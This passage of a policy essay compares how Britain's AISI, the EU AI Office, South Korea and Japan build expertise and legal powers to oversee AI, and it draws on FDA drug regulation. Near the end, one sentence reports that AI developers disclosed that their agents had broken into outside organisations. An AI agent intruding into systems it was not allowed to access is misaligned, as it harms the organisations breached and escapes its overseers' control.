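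Building expertise first is also faster. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. AISI and its predecessor, which began work in June 2023, did not have to wait for a law. Legislating first also risks writing technical details into law before anyone in government understands them. South Korea's safety duties, for example, covered no model when they took effect, according to the ministry. A country with an experienced testing team could write better rules.

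The main weakness of the British approach is that the laws may never follow. In February 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* noted that draft British legislation might exist within a few months. The government's plans in October 2026 still contained no clear new power over developers. Working closely with companies may make a government less inclined to legislate. Earlier research on the institutes, cited in *Signals in the Noise*, warned of this and of the risk that a testing body comes to share the interests of the companies it depends on.

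Legal powers matter when a company or a minister stops cooperating. No statute fixes AISI's remit, so ministers can change it by announcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the remit in 15 months and objects that the change of name from "safety" to "security" removed the concerns of civil society groups. A statute would have given opponents a chance to debate such changes and vote on them in Parliament.

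Without powers over models, governments also tend to act late. In the countries that Schwab and colleagues studied, bans apply to what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as to what the system can do. Officials enforcing bans on uses usually have to wait until somebody has misused the system. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities, backed by a power to stop their release, would let officials act before harm occurs.

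Supporters of legal powers also expect them to help governments secure access and funding. The evidence on funding is mixed at best, as the contrast between Germany and South Korea shows. Legal powers have helped more with getting information, since the European Commission could send formal requests to companies that had ignored informal questions. They have done little to help governments get access to unreleased models, which the AI Act mostly does not regulate during testing.

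A third view is that one body should have both technical expertise and decision-making authority. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) recommends this for policing, where an independent body of technical experts would decide when the evidence is good enough for the police to use general-purpose AI. It cites Singapore's AI Verify and the national AI safety institutes as proof that this is feasible. These examples show that governments can gather experts in one place, but AI Verify is a voluntary toolkit and most of the institutes cannot compel anyone. The EU's AI Office comes closer because it has both technical staff and strong powers, but it is part of the European Commission and so is not independent in the same way.

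Drug regulation has a longer history than AI regulation. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration came to control which drugs Americans could buy. A 1938 law required companies to apply to the agency before selling a new drug. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, one of its reviewers, found the safety data for thalidomide unconvincing and kept asking for more. The drug caused severe birth defects in other countries, and in 1962 Congress gave the agency much stronger powers.

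Frances Kelsey needed the 1938 drug law to hold up the thalidomide application and her medical training to see what was wrong with it. Her success then helped the US Food and Drug Administration win more authority. This suggests that a government can start with either expertise or legal powers, provided it adds the other before a dangerous product arrives. On present evidence, Britain's approach of starting with expertise has been better for discovering what models can do, while the EU's approach of starting with powers has been better for getting answers from reluctant companies.

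### Why a dozen cases cannot settle the matter

The table's 12 rows are too few to test the seven explanations separately and reliably, since explanations that are each either present or absent can combine in 128 ways. Several of them also tend to occur together. AISI, which has the largest known technical team, had a prime minister's backing, a large budget, flexible pay, open recruitment and close ties to American intelligence. Any one of these advantages might have been enough to build that team, or AISI might have needed all of them.

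These factors can also cause one another. Sunak's backing probably helped AISI get its exemptions from the civil service rules. If so, the effects of the backing and the exemptions are hard to separate. Doing so would require comparing AISI with a body that has strong political backing but follows ordinary rules. Japan's institute has been roughly in that position since December 2025, but it is too early to judge the result.

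The cases are not independent. Japan's prime minister took her staffing target from the UK's AISI, and Germany, Spain and France all apply the same EU law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that AISI has publicly released its evaluation software, Inspect, so other countries can use some of its technical work without repeating it. Two institutes provide less evidence about what explains the differences between states when one copied the other than when they developed separately.

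Wang's study also cannot show whether countries would have strengthened their capacity without competition in AI, because he chose four that all did so in response to it. He followed what the philosopher John Stuart Mill called the method of agreement, in which the researcher looks for what otherwise different cases with the same outcome have in common. This can suggest a cause, but to test it, Wang would need to see whether a country whose leaders felt little rivalry invested less.

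The study of disinformation laws has a related problem. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* could not separate the effects of new laws from those of extra capacity because both changed in the same period. Its planned remedy is to record staff, funding, caseloads and results for each enforcement unit from 2027. Researchers on AI oversight would benefit from the same data, particularly if they collected it every year and counted technical staff separately.

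Until then, comparisons between closely matched cases are more informative than a score for every country. These tell the most:

| Comparison | What stays roughly the same | What differs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI in April and September 2026 | Staff, budget, legal powers | Decisions by Anthropic and the US government | Expertise alone does not secure access |
| AISI and CAISI | Founding month, lack of legal powers, top ordinary pay | Money, political support, developers at home | Developers at home do not produce a large testing team |
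| AISI and i.AI | Country, department, founding month as permanent bodies | Pay, hiring rules, backing, type of work | Exemptions help, though backing may explain part of the gap |
| South Korea and Japan | Wealth, US alliance, use of an older institute | South Korea's ministry can impose fines | A law with penalties need not bring many testers |
| AI Office before and after August 2, 2026 | Staff | Legal powers | Powers help to get information from companies |

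The comparison of AISI with itself five months apart is the strongest, because little else could have changed in that time. But it is only one episode and concerns access rather than staff. The AI Office comparison is weaker than it looks, because the companies might have become more forthcoming even without the Commission's new powers. Only days before those powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations.

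South Korea and Japan are a less exact comparison, because their institutes publish different staff figures and South Korea's ministry has promised not to impose fines until at least January 2027. If the ministry then starts inspecting developers and still has only six evaluators, the case against relying on a legal mandate will be much stronger. If it hires engineers because it needs them for inspections, it will be a good example for those who think legal powers should come first.
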